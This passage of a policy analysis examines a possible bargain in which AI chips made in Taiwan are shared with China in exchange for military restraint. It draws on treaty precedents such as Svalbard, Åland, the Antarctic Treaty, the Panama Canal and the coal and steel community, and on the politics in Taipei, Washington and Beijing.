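Political assurances are the hardest to check because outsiders cannot observe what governments intend. Mazarr and colleagues suggest that Washington say it neither seeks Taiwan's permanent separation nor opposes peaceful unification. Beijing would confirm that it prefers peaceful means and would use force only in the extreme cases set out in its Anti-Secession Law of 2005. One of those cases is that the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted", which Beijing would judge for itself. Taipei could promise not to change its constitutional status. Its president, Lai Ching-te, would find that difficult if it sounded like accepting Beijing's claim, since he describes Taiwan as already sovereign and independent.

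### A pledge not to attack the fabs

An agreement between India and Pakistan could serve as a model for protecting particular sites. In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. On 31 December 1988 the two governments promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January each government gives the other a list of its sites with their latitude and longitude.

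The agreement between India and Pakistan has no inspectors, and each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list of nuclear sites in 1992. The agreement also did not remove the fear of attack. In May 1998, just before its nuclear tests, Pakistan said it expected India to strike its nuclear sites. But the two governments have exchanged lists every year, including in January 2002, when their armies were massed on the border.

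India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities faced its hardest test in May 2025, when India struck air bases close to places connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India denied hitting a nuclear site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency found no release of radiation from one. The two governments exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities again on 1 January 2026. Nobody can prove that the agreement prevented an attack, since both countries have nuclear weapons and good reasons to leave each other's reactors alone. But it does show that enemies can keep a narrow promise through fighting and years of hostility.

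Taiwan's case is harder. India and Pakistan signed as states, and each had sites the other could strike in retaliation. Taiwan could offer China something similar by promising not to strike fabs on the mainland, though McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to threaten those fabs. The United States might have to make a promise too. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said in 2023 that America and its allies would never let TSMC's factories fall into Chinese hands. If Washington and Taipei both promised to leave the fabs intact under any circumstances, they would give up the threat of destroying them as a deterrent.

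A list of fabs would reveal little, because TSMC publishes their locations, but a list of the substations, pipelines and gas terminals that supply them would be much more useful to an attacker. The protected system's boundary would also be hard to define, because the fabs share a power grid with the rest of the island. A cyberattack could stop production without damaging anything on the list.

The wording would worry both Beijing and Taipei. If Beijing promised Washington not to bomb certain buildings in Taiwan, it would give a foreign government a say over the island. People in Taiwan might ask whether the promise made everything else a legitimate target. A broader pledge to leave civilian industry and energy alone would partly address that concern, but Beijing would have to give up more.

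### How to include Taipei

Beijing won't sign anything that treats Taipei as an equal government, so the simplest deal would be between Washington and Beijing. That could break US promises to Taiwan. In the Six Assurances of 1982, the Reagan administration said that it had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales, would not mediate between the two sides and would not press Taiwan to negotiate. Congress never wrote the assurances into binding law, but the Taiwan Relations Act, which is binding, bases arms sales on Taiwan's defense needs. Washington can therefore offer China chips in exchange for restraint more easily than it can offer to withhold Taiwan's weapons.

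Washington could still sell Taiwan fewer weapons if the danger fell. In August 1982, the same month the United States told Beijing it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually, Reagan wrote in a private memorandum that the quantity and quality of the weapons should depend entirely on the threat from China. Under this approach, Washington would make its own decision based on how Chinese forces behaved. Beijing would have less incentive to reduce the threat than under an explicit deal, because it would have no agreed reduction in arms sales to point to.

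The three governments could make parallel statements instead of a joint agreement. Beijing would announce that it would not interfere with industry or energy supplies on the island, and Taipei would announce that it would not attack industry on the mainland. On the same day, Washington would announce what it would license as long as both kept their word. China and the United States similarly set out separate positions on Taiwan in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. The weakness is that each government could reinterpret or withdraw its statement without owing the others an explanation.

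Unofficial bodies could settle the details. In 1990 the Red Cross organisations of China and Taiwan agreed how to return illegal migrants and criminal suspects across the strait, which let both governments cooperate without recognising each other. Scholars and former officials from all three sides also meet occasionally. These meetings would be a good place to test the wording of the statements if the participants could speak for their governments. Beijing prefers to deal with Taiwan's main opposition party, the Kuomintang, which can't commit the government.

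### Trading export relief for restraint

The table shows one order in which the governments could exchange these measures. It begins with promises that require only small concessions and are easy to check.

| Stage | China | United States | Taiwan | Check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concludes the crisis memorandum and answers test calls | Licenses a small monthly quota of H200-class chips | Offers to reopen the cross-strait hotline | Three months of answered calls |
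| 2 | Gives 14 days' notice of large exercises and observes the median line | Promises the quota for two years and gives notice of its own exercises nearby | Gives the same notice and observes the line | Six months of radar and satellite records |
| 3 | Pledges not to attack or blockade the fabs, their power supply or the tankers | Lets approved Chinese companies order AI chips from TSMC | Pledges not to attack fabs on the mainland | A year of undisturbed shipping |
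| 4 | Limits landing ships near the strait | Allows larger orders and limits some missile deployments, if its allies agree | Repeats that it will not change its formal status | Continuing satellite checks |

Either side could stop after stage 1 without losing much. At 50,000 chips a month, China would have received 150,000 after three months, and Washington would have a working hotline, which it wants anyway. If China stopped giving notice of exercises in stage 2, Washington could hold back the next month's chips. It should not ship a year's quota in advance, because China could then keep the chips and resume its surprise exercises.

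Beijing would face more risk at stage 3, because Washington could ban an order after a Chinese company had designed the chip for TSMC's process. The United States could reduce that risk by promising to let TSMC finish orders it had already accepted, except after an attack or blockade. Congress could also interrupt the sequence by passing the Blackwell ban.

Small breaches would cause most of the arguments. One aircraft across the median line should not end the deal, but Washington could delay a month's shipment after repeated crossings and stop all shipments after a blockade. Beijing would need a similar scale of responses to American breaches. Analysts counted Washington's new chip controls in November among the tests facing the truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). If the two sides had agreed on such a scale, Beijing might have answered the controls by suspending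 its notice of exercises.

Chip deliveries would have to continue for as long as China maintained its restraint, because after a final delivery China would have nothing left to lose by ending that restraint. The hotline should stay open even if the rest of the deal collapsed, since the two militaries would most need to talk then.

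## The legal form: treaties that share or neutralise a place, and how Taiwan could be bound

A chip bargain could consist of a few export licences or a treaty that changed Taiwan's status. The choice affects how easily a government could withdraw from it and whether Taiwan's government could sign at all.

### Why the law of the commons does not fit

The law of the high seas, outer space and the deep seabed covers places where nobody lives and no state governs. By contrast, Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, has more than 400,000 residents, a mayor and courts.

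The deep seabed is the nearest match to a chip industry, because companies need expensive machines to extract anything from it and an international body decides who may mine there. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls it the "common heritage of mankind". IMOA's *Article 136* reproduces the relevant rules, under which no state may claim any part of the seabed and no person or company may own it. The International Seabed Authority holds the rights for everyone, and a mining company can own only the minerals it brings up under the Authority's rules. Applying these rules to Taiwan would end the island's jurisdiction over its own land and take the fabs away from TSMC's shareholders.

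The seabed rules also show how hard it is to make countries share technology. The convention originally required members to share seabed revenue and mining technology, and UNCLOS Debate's *1994 agreement removed obligations of member states to transfer technology* attributes the American refusal to ratify to objections to these rules. The 1994 agreement dropped both duties, but the United States still has not ratified. It now handles applications to mine in international waters under its own law. One applicant, a Canadian company, expected a decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If Washington would not let an international authority transfer seabed-mining equipment, it is unlikely to accept an authority with similar powers over chipmaking.

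### Svalbard: equal business rights under one sovereign

In the early twentieth century, companies from several countries mined coal on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago that no state governed. *The Svalbard Treaty* (1920) gave Norway "full and absolute sovereignty" over the islands. In return, Norway lets the other parties' citizens and companies trade, mine and run industries there "on a footing of absolute equality". Norway may not build naval bases or fortifications, and nobody may use the islands for "warlike purposes".

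Norway also may not restrict exports from Svalbard to one member country more tightly than exports to another. Under a similar clause, Taipei could not block a shipment to China that it would allow to the United States. But the clause would not lift American export controls, so Washington would have to make a matching promise.

Norway runs Svalbard itself, without international inspectors. The Norwegian Government's *Framework under international law* explains that only states can demand equal treatment under the Svalbard Treaty, so a company that believes Norway has discriminated against it needs its own government to complain.

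The Svalbard treaty has lasted a century and has more than 40 member states, including China, Russia and the United States. Russians kept a coal-mining town on the islands throughout the Cold War. The ban on warlike use failed in the Second World War, when Germany set up weather stations on the islands and its warships shelled the settlements. Norway now keeps few forces there besides coast guard patrols, according to the Svalbard Museum. Norway and some other members still disagree about whether the members' equal rights extend to the seabed around the islands.

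The first article of the Svalbard Treaty recognises Norway's sovereignty over the islands, whereas Beijing and Taipei disagree about who has sovereignty over Taiwan. The treaty also grants the wrong kind of business rights. It lets foreign companies mine coal on Svalbard but gives them no right to buy Norway's coal. A similar rule for Taiwan would let a Chinese company build a fab there without giving it any right to buy chips from TSMC.

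Article 10 of the 1920 Svalbard Treaty is a more useful model for Taiwan. The signatories did not yet recognise the new government in Russia, so they gave Russian citizens and companies the same rights as their own and let them submit land claims through Denmark. A chip agreement could likewise give rights and duties to companies in Taiwan without naming the state they belong to.

### Åland: self-government without soldiers

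The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland. After Finland became independent in 1917, the Swedish-speaking islanders wanted to join Sweden. In June 1921, the League of Nations decided that the islands belonged to Finland but ordered Finland to give them extended autonomy (Finland 100, *Important dates*). Spiliopoulou (2025) describes the autonomy, the protection of Swedish, the ban on military forces and the neutral status as parts of one settlement, with international guarantees from the beginning.

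Ten states agreed the military terms that October in the *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (1921). Finland may not fortify the islands, no country may keep troops or bases there, and nobody may make weapons there or bring them in. Finland can send police, extra forces in an emergency and one or two light warships on visits. In wartime the islands are a neutral zone, but Finland may lay mines to protect them and resist a sudden attack until the other signatories can help.

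The League's Council was supposed to enforce this. Its decisions had to be unanimous, not counting the vote of the accused state. If the other members could not all agree, each signatory could still take any measure that two-thirds of them recommended. Excluding the accused state's vote would be a good rule to copy, because a government should not be able to block action against its own breach. The obvious successor to the Council is the UN Security Council, but China and the United States can each veto the use of force or sanctions there.

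Jansson (2020), in *The implementation of an international Decision at the Local Level*, finds that Åland's autonomy works fairly well now but did not always in its first three decades. Finland fortified the islands during the Second World War and then had to remove the defences. The islands' neutral status survived the end of the League of Nations in 1946, partly because Finland's peace treaty with the Allies repeated the ban on military forces. It was also easy to maintain because Finland, Sweden and the Soviet Union each wanted the others to keep their troops off the islands.

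Taiwan would sacrifice much more than Åland under the military terms. Åland has about 30,000 people and could rely on Finland's army on the mainland. Taiwan would give up its only army while China kept its forces across the strait. The ban on making war material would also cause trouble for TSMC, because a processor can go into a missile as easily as into a server.

The convention calls Åland "an integral part of the Republic of Finland". If Taiwan had the same status within China, the result would resemble "one country, two systems" with foreign guarantors. China made a similar promise about Hong Kong in 1984, when it agreed with Britain, in a treaty registered at the United Nations, that the territory would keep its own system for 50 years after 1997. In 2017 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the treaty no longer had any practical significance. Britain protested but had no way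 to enforce the treaty.

### Antarctica: leaving the claims where they are

By the 1950s the Antarctic claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised no country's claim but reserved the right to make their own. The governments wanted to continue their research there and keep the Cold War out. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Under Article IV, no member gives up its claim or accepts anyone else's, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim.

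That article is the most useful clause for Taiwan in any of these treaties. Suppose a Chinese inspector entered a fab in Tainan on a permit from Taiwan's government. With a similar clause, Beijing could say it had not recognised that government, and Taipei could say it had not accepted Chinese authority over the fab. Even a short agreement about inspections could include such a clause.

Voting members of the Antarctic Treaty may send observers to inspect any station at any time, and the observers answer only to their own country's courts. New measures need the consent of every voting member, which makes the system slow but means that no claimant can be outvoted. The treaty has held up well, even when Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Both countries stayed in the treaty and kept the fighting out of the area it covers.

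Antarctica's disputed territory can go without an accepted government because it has no permanent population, but someone has to collect taxes and prosecute crimes in Taiwan. A clause like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty could keep an inspection from changing the island's legal status, but it would not remove Beijing's larger worry that elections and military ties are moving Taiwan further from China. Taiwan also could not easily join a treaty like this one, because it is open only to members of the United Nations and other states that the voting members invite.

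### Panama: a canal open to everyone

The United States built the Panama Canal and controlled it and a strip of land on either side for most of the twentieth century. Panamanians wanted it back, and riots in 1964 killed more than 20 people. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter and Omar Torrijos, Panama's leader, signed one treaty to hand over the canal by the end of 1999 and another to keep it open afterwards.

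Under the *Treaty Concerning the Permanent Neutrality and Operation of the Panama Canal* (1977), Panama alone operates the canal, but ships of all nations may use it in peace and war "on terms of entire equality". The reason given in Article II, which supporters of shared access would recognise, is that a canal open to everyone should not become a "target of reprisals" when other countries fight.

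The US Senate insisted on a way to enforce the treaty. If anything closes the canal or interferes with its operation, the United States and Panama may each act alone to reopen it, including by force inside Panama. The Senate also had the treaty specify that American and Panamanian warships can go to the head of the line in an emergency.

A similar right to use force could be dangerous in Taiwan. If China could use force to restart the fabs, a power cut in Tainan could give it a legal excuse to land troops. If only the United States had that right, Beijing would see the agreement as a defence pact.

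The canal has stayed open under Panamanian management, but Panama itself has been less secure. When the United States invaded in 1989 to remove the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, it gave protecting the canal treaties as one of its reasons. In his inaugural address in January 2025, Trump complained that China was operating the canal and said "we're taking it back". The neutrality treaty will stay in force until both countries agree on another, according to the magazine El Faro.

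A canal is also easier to share than a fab. A ship usually passes through in less than a day, and the operator has little reason to care what it does next. Panama must let foreign warships through without inspecting them or asking where they are going. If TSMC had to treat its customers that way, the Chinese army could buy its chips. American supporters of shared access want the buyer's identity and use of the chips to remain open to checks for years after the sale.

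### Coal and steel: a joint authority over war industries

After the Second World War, France feared that Germany would rebuild its army with coal and steel from the Ruhr. West Germany wanted the Allies to lift their controls on those industries. The two countries signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It put all six countries' coal and steel under common rules but did not change who owned the companies. Customers in comparable positions got "equal access to the sources of production", and members could not limit exports to each other.

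A nine-member High Authority ran the system. No more than two members could come from one country, and none could take instructions from a government. They decided by majority, and their decisions bound companies directly. The Authority's officials could check company records with the same powers as tax inspectors, but had to protect trade secrets. A company that gave false information could be fined up to 1% of its annual coal and steel revenue. A fine of 1% of TSMC's expected revenue this year would be almost $1.8 billion.

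The Authority could withhold payments from governments that broke the rules. With the consent of two-thirds of the member governments, it could also let other members retaliate. A Court of Justice heard appeals.

Under the treaty, ministers facing a shortage would first try to agree unanimously on how to share out supplies. If they failed, the High Authority would divide supplies among the countries according to consumption and exports, wherever the coal or steel came from. If a chip authority divided wafers according to past purchases, Chinese customers would get about 9% of them, based on TSMC's 2025 revenue shares. Beijing would object that export controls had kept those purchases low.

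The Community lasted its full 50 years, until 2002, when the European Union took over its work. But the High Authority had less power in practice than on paper. In 1959, when coal was piling up unsold, national ministers refused to let it declare a crisis and impose production quotas. France and Germany stayed at peace, but the treaty wasn't the only reason. American troops were on the continent, and both countries feared the Soviet Union.

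Every member of the European Coal and Steel Community put its own coal and steel industries under the High Authority. A joint board for Taiwan's chips would control Taiwanese factories, while the United States kept control of its design software and China kept control of its rare earths. A closer copy of the Community would put all three under joint control.

The voting would also be lopsided. On a board with two members each from the United States, China and Taiwan and one each from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, five of the nine would come from the United States or its allies, and the Taiwanese members would often side with them. The European members trusted each other enough to accept losing a vote occasionally.

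### Who could sign for Taiwan

Few governments would accept Taiwan's signature as that of a state. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counts 142 countries that support Beijing's position on the island and another 40 that, like the United States, stop short of accepting that position. Only 12 countries officially recognise Taiwan, according to *Why Taiwan's last 12 allies support it in US-China rivalry* (Birchard and Carneri, 2026). Beijing would refuse to sign any treaty that listed Taiwan as a state.

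Washington and Beijing could sign a treaty without Taiwan, but they could not carry it out. A treaty does not normally bind anyone who has not consented to it, and only Taipei can order a fab to let inspectors in. If Beijing signed on Taiwan's behalf, the treaty would also settle the dispute over Taiwan's status in Beijing's favour, without Taiwan taking part.

Governments have found several ways round the problem, and China has accepted some of them.

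The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits any "separate customs territory" that fully controls its own foreign trade, whether or not it is a state. Hong Kong is a member, and Taiwan joined in January 2002, three weeks after China, as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. Taiwan has the same duties as other members and can bring a complaint against China. A chip agreement could use the same name for Taiwan, and Beijing would find it hard to call that a new concession.

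But WTO membership doesn't guarantee a country chips. WTO rules forbid many limits on exports but make an exception for a country's essential security. China brought a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, and Washington replied that the WTO should not judge its national security. The WTO's appeals body has not had enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so a country that loses can stall the ruling by appealing.

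Fishing, which involves a real commons, offers another model. Taiwan has one of the largest tuna fleets in the Pacific, so the countries that manage the western Pacific's tuna needed its cooperation. They created the category of "fishing entity" so that Taiwan could agree in writing to follow their rules and take part in their commission, which has China as a member. A chip treaty could have a similar side document for a "manufacturing entity".

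The closest precedent for inspecting fabs comes from nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected sensitive plants in Taiwan for decades without recognising its government. The United States used to check Taiwan's nuclear material under a 1955 agreement. Taipei and Washington then passed the task to the IAEA through a three-way agreement, reproduced in the agency's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). The agency expelled Taipei in favour of Beijing in December 1971 but continued its inspections. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission says that Taiwan accepted wider checks in 1998 through an exchange of letters, before most of the agency's members did.

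Taiwan can make promises that American law recognises. The Taiwan Relations Act lets the United States make agreements with Taiwan through an unofficial office, the American Institute in Taiwan, and Taiwan signs through a similar one. In 2023 Congress passed a law approving a trade agreement that the two offices had signed.

Each government could also bind itself by a public declaration. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had to keep its public promises to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although it had signed no treaty on the subject. Egypt registered a declaration at the United Nations in 1957 that it would keep the Suez Canal open to all nations. But Egypt went on turning away Israeli ships, and war closed the canal to all ships from 1967 to 1975. Taiwan could not register a declaration at the United Nations, but its legislature could write the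 promise into law.

Companies can make contracts without any of these arrangements. TSMC and a Chinese customer could agree to send disputes to arbitrators in Singapore, and courts on both sides of the strait can enforce arbitrators' awards. A contract would help if TSMC gave the customer's wafers to another buyer, but much less if Washington banned the sale, because such contracts usually excuse a supplier that has to obey an export law.

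### Light, middle and heavy forms

The parts above could make a very small arrangement or a very large one. The table compares three sizes.

| | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Sales contracts and export licences | Trade and inspection agreement | Treaty neutralising Taiwan |
| Who takes part | TSMC, its customers and the licensing governments | Washington, Beijing and Taipei, with Taiwan as a customs territory | The same three, with other powers as guarantors |
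| Durability | Until a government changes its rules | A fixed term, such as five years | Meant to be permanent |
| Taiwan's autonomy | Almost unchanged | Outside inspectors and less control over exports | Limits on allies, foreign bases and perhaps arms |
| Ease of exit | Very easy for Washington and Beijing | Possible after a notice period | Legally hard, and riskiest for Taiwan |

The light form needs almost no new law. It could cover a trial quota of older processors without anyone having to discuss Taiwan's status. But the US government could end the supply in a day, and the Blackwell ban, if it passes, would exclude newer processors.

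The middle form could consist of three linked agreements: one between the American and Chinese governments, one between the American and Taiwanese representative offices, and one between the private bodies that used to negotiate across the strait. They would only take effect together, like the two Panama treaties, which entered into force on the same day. Each would include a version of Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, and an outside agency would carry out inspections, as one already does for Taiwan's nuclear material.

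If Congress approved the American part of the deal by law, that law could override the Blackwell ban and would make the deal harder for a later president to abandon. The law would need only ordinary majorities in both houses, while a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. The Senate approved the Panama neutrality treaty in 1978 with one vote to spare.

A notice period would make the supply more dependable, but it would also commit Washington to shipping chips after it had lost confidence in Beijing. With a quota of 50,000 processors a month, two years' notice would mean shipping another 1.2 million processors, and three months' notice another 150,000. The agreement could require long notice for ordinary withdrawal but allow immediate suspension after an attack or blockade. The governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as a blockade, or let an independent panel decide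 within days.

A neutral country doesn't have to disarm. Switzerland has kept an army through two centuries of neutrality, and Austria has had one since it declared itself neutral in 1955. Taiwan could accept neutrality without Åland's ban on troops, provided the treaty let it keep buying weapons. It would still have to give up on a formal alliance, and probably most of its military cooperation with the United States.

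Neutrality treaties have a mixed record. The European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and it lasted until Germany invaded in 1914. Britain honoured the guarantee by going to war, but Germany occupied most of the country for four years. Fourteen governments, including those in Washington and Beijing, signed a declaration on the neutrality of Laos in 1962. North Vietnam kept its troops there, and the United States fought a secret war in the country for years.

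If the heavy form failed, Taiwan would also suffer most. China could break the treaty with the forces it already had, and the United States could leave and lose mainly its influence. If Taiwan had let its military ties lapse, it would need years to rebuild them, because new weapons take years to arrive and crews take time to train. A neutrality treaty that let Taiwan keep its defences and continue buying arms would reduce that danger but give Beijing much less.

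## Whether the three governments would agree

None of the three governments seems to have asked for a shared-access arrangement. Washington is trying to bring chip production to the United States, Beijing is trying to do without Taiwanese chips, and Taipei wants the United States to keep depending on Taiwan. The terms they would accept can only be inferred from their statements and agreements on narrower matters.

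### Taiwan's parties

Taiwan's politicians agree that the fabs should stay on the island. In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked for a "50-50 split" in which the United States would make half the chips it uses. Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier and chief negotiator, answered that Taiwan had never committed to such a split and would not agree to one, the Taipei Times reported. The opposition was angrier. A legislator from the Kuomintang (KMT) called the idea "exploitation and plunder", and the chairman of the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) said it would hollow out the island's technology industry.

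Taiwan's parties disagree about China. In Asia Times, Roy describes the KMT as seeking peace through partial integration with China, while the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) keeps its distance and builds ties with friendly countries. KMT politicians have urged TSMC to suspend its American investments. Ma Ying-jeou, a former KMT president, accused the government of "selling TSMC" to Washington as a protection fee.

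The KMT's new leader, Cheng Li-wun, later met Xi in Beijing and proposed permanent channels for dialogue to prevent war. She based them on opposition to independence and on the "1992 consensus", which the KMT takes to mean that both sides accept one China but define it differently. China then announced ten incentives for Taiwan, including plans to let individual tourists from Shanghai and Fujian visit again. President Lai's office replied that such exchanges should not come with political conditions.

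A KMT government could probably negotiate with Beijing more easily than Lai can. But the party's complaints about TSMC have mainly concerned the fabs in Arizona, and reserving wafers for Chinese AI companies would go far beyond addressing those complaints.

The DPP government has presented Taiwan as America's partner against China. In *Foreign Affairs* in November 2026, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung argued that the United States needs an advantage in energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications to win the AI race, and that it needs Taiwan to get one (Voice of America, 2026). He had used the same five layers in an earlier newspaper article, *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race* (2026), where he warned that the whole system would collapse if one layer were missing.

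Lin also answered Trump's repeated charge that Taiwan stole America's chip industry, saying that the two countries had divided the work in a way that benefited both. The State Department responded in friendly terms but did not mention defending the island, and it made a point of welcoming TSMC's investment in Arizona.

Lin's government would find it hard to offer China a share of the chips after telling Washington that the United States needs them to beat China. Many Americans would take the offer as proof that Taiwan was not on their side. Taipei would need Washington to publicly support sharing the chips first.

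Taiwan also tries to keep its newest manufacturing processes at home. Officials have described an "N-2" rule that requires TSMC's foreign fabs to stay two generations behind its most advanced ones in Taiwan. But Trump said that the Arizona fab on which TSMC broke ground in December 2026 would make 1.4-nanometre chips, a generation TSMC plans to start producing in Taiwan in 2028. Unless TSMC has two newer generations in production in Taiwan by the time the Arizona fab opens, Taiwan's government will have to relax the rule or delay the fab.

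### What voters might accept

Taiwanese voters have long preferred to leave the island's status alone. National Chengchi University in Taipei has polled them since 1994, and in its recent surveys more than 80% want some version of the status quo, although they differ over what should follow it. About 1% want unification and roughly 5% want independence as soon as possible. In polls for the government's Mainland Affairs Council, more than 80% regularly reject "one country, two systems".

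Some Taiwanese have supported neutrality, including Annette Lu, Taiwan's vice president under the DPP from 2000 to 2008, who has campaigned for a referendum on making Taiwan permanently neutral. Neither main party has adopted the idea, and no widely reported poll seems to have covered neutrality in exchange for shared chips. Support for the status quo doesn't show whether Taiwanese voters would accept sharing, because people could describe it as either protecting the status quo or ending it.

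The local elections of 28 November 2026 don't settle the question either. The KMT lost three of its 14 top city and county posts, while the DPP won ten and narrowly led the national vote. In an interview that Ronkin (2026) summarised, the Stanford sociologist Pei-Chia Lan said that issues such as housing and childcare decided these races, and that relations with China and the United States would dominate the 2028 presidential election. She expects the KMT and the TPP to keep cooperating. Together they have a majority in the legislature, so Lai would need some of their votes to get a chip agreement approved.

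### The Taiwanese interest in serving both markets

Taiwan has a commercial reason to want customers in both the United States and China. In *Taiwan Needs to Preserve the Globalized Semiconductor Industry*, a commentary for a Washington think tank where he was a research intern, Huang (2024) argues that export controls push Chinese companies towards Chinese suppliers, which then take the market for older chips from Taiwan. The United States responds to China's progress by tightening the controls and building more fabs at home, which takes some of Taiwan's advanced business too. Each round makes both countries less dependent on Taiwan.

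Huang wanted Taipei to seek exemptions from American rules like those Japan and the Netherlands had won for their equipment makers. He also suggested that Taiwan act as a mediator and build more fabs in China for older chips.

Huang's commercial argument has become weaker for TSMC. He wrote that nearly 60% of Taiwan's chips went to mainland China, though many of those chips go into phones and computers that China exports. Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) cites media reports that Chinese customers accounted for only 7% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. TSMC can sell everything it makes to other customers. The argument still holds for Taiwan's smaller chipmakers, which compete with Chinese fabs and aren't benefiting from the AI boom as TSMC is.

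Huang's political argument, which Hsu had also made, is more durable. If the United States and China both stop needing Taiwan, neither has an economic reason to protect it. The DPP's answer is to make the United States need Taiwan more. That works as long as the United States is willing to protect the island, and Taiwan has little control over whether it stays willing.

### The objection that the chips are not theirs to share

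The most serious objection to a shared-access arrangement is that Washington and Beijing would be deciding what happens to a democracy's main industry. Roy puts chips at 15% of Taiwan's economy, while Huang puts them at 18% of the economy and 40% of exports. If two foreign powers decided who could buy the chips, Taiwanese voters would lose control of the industry that pays for much of their public spending and gives their government most of its influence abroad.

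The bargain would also reward China for threatening force. A smaller country that saw Taiwan lose control of its chips this way would learn that a stronger neighbour can threaten it until other governments offer up its assets to ease the tension. The Taiwanese would suffer first if the bargain failed, though they would have had the least say in its terms.

Supporters can reply that Taiwan has already lost some of this control. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington decide which Chinese companies TSMC may supply, and Taiwanese voters never approved it. Sharing could even return some sales to Taiwan. This is a good argument for giving Taipei more say over American controls, but not for making a second decision without its consent.

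A vote in Taiwan would answer much of the objection if the voters were free to say no. Taiwan already holds referendums, which pass if a majority votes yes and the yes votes come from at least a quarter of eligible voters. On the day of the November elections, voters approved a KMT proposal to repeal the policy of phasing out nuclear power.

American pressure makes it less certain that Taiwan could choose freely. Lutnick warned in January 2026 that chip tariffs could reach 100% if production did not move. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) reports that in September the head of operations at ASE, the world's largest chip-packaging company, endorsed manufacturing abroad and added, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that." Trump has also suggested that a large arms delivery could depend on how relations with Beijing develop, a remark that Lai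 had to address in his anniversary speech in May, according to the Taipei Times. If Washington presented a sharing plan while the tariffs and the arms delivery were still in question, a yes vote in Taiwan would be weak evidence of what people wanted. Washington would have to promise beforehand that a refusal would not affect tariffs or arms deliveries.

### China's claim and its drive for self-reliance

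Beijing wants Taiwan with or without its chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, argues that the AI race has raised the island's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted unification long before large language models existed. The article cites a Chinese proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries. It argues that Xi would not be cutting his own AI industry off from Taiwan's fabs if they were his reason for wanting the island.

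The proposed ban is weaker evidence than it appears because it would fit either a peaceful drive for self-reliance or preparation for an attack. A government that expected a war to stop the fabs would also want its companies to leave TSMC beforehand. In either case, the ban suggests that Beijing puts a low value on access, which is what a shared arrangement would offer.

*China is considering export controls on AI technologies* (Shilov, 2026) reported in July that the ban was only under consideration. In October, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (DIGITIMES, 2026) described proposed rules that cover chip design as well as AI models and large computing clusters. Depending on the final wording, a Chinese company that sent a design to TSMC might be exporting controlled technology, and Beijing could then approve or refuse each order.

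Washington is also restricting the production of Chinese AI chips in Taiwan. After new American rules took effect on 19 November, TSMC began halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Making Chinese AI designs at Taiwanese fabs, the most promising form of sharing, would now require both governments to reverse their policies.

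Chinese officials and state media nonetheless condemn Taiwan for restricting sales. When Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Taipei might limit AI chip exports to every customer in mainland China, an expert in the Global Times accused the DPP of turning a "high-tech island" into a "hollowed-out island" to please Washington. China's foreign ministry made a similar complaint after Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC in 2025. The following month, China's commerce ministry banned exports of goods with possible military uses to eight Taiwanese organisations.

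Beijing's objection to losing the chips makes more sense as a complaint about authority than about supply, because Beijing discourages its companies from buying them. It regards Taiwan as a Chinese province with no right to run a foreign trade policy against the rest of the country. Roy quotes an expert from an earlier Global Times article who said Taiwan's only choice was to integrate with the mainland's chip industry. Integration would give Beijing the chips without a foreign government's permission, so a quota licensed by Washington would be a poor substitute.

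### Could Beijing accept a neutral Taiwan?

Whether the three governments would agree depends on whose territory the neutral island would be. Lu's version treats Taiwan as a country that can declare itself neutral, as Austria did. Beijing would see this as independence with foreign guarantees and would almost certainly refuse.

A neutral Taiwan inside China would fit Beijing's claim, but Beijing now promises less than it used to. Its 1993 policy paper on Taiwan said that after unification the island could keep its own armed forces and that Beijing would not station troops there. A new paper in 2022 left out the promise not to station troops. The 1993 offer did not include foreign guarantors, and China's Anti-Secession Law bars outside forces from interfering in settling the Taiwan question. The polls on "one country, two systems" suggest that Taiwanese voters would also reject neutrality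 inside China.

That leaves an arrangement that takes no position on sovereignty. Beijing tolerates ambiguity when it can describe the situation as a step toward unification. It would find a permanent freeze difficult to accept because Xi has said the problem cannot be passed from one generation to the next. A renewable five-year agreement on chips and military restraint would not contradict him. Beijing might even accept a period in which nobody stationed new forces on the island, provided the agreement did not call this neutrality. But it would still have to restrain its own forces, which it has so far treated as something it has no obligation to do.

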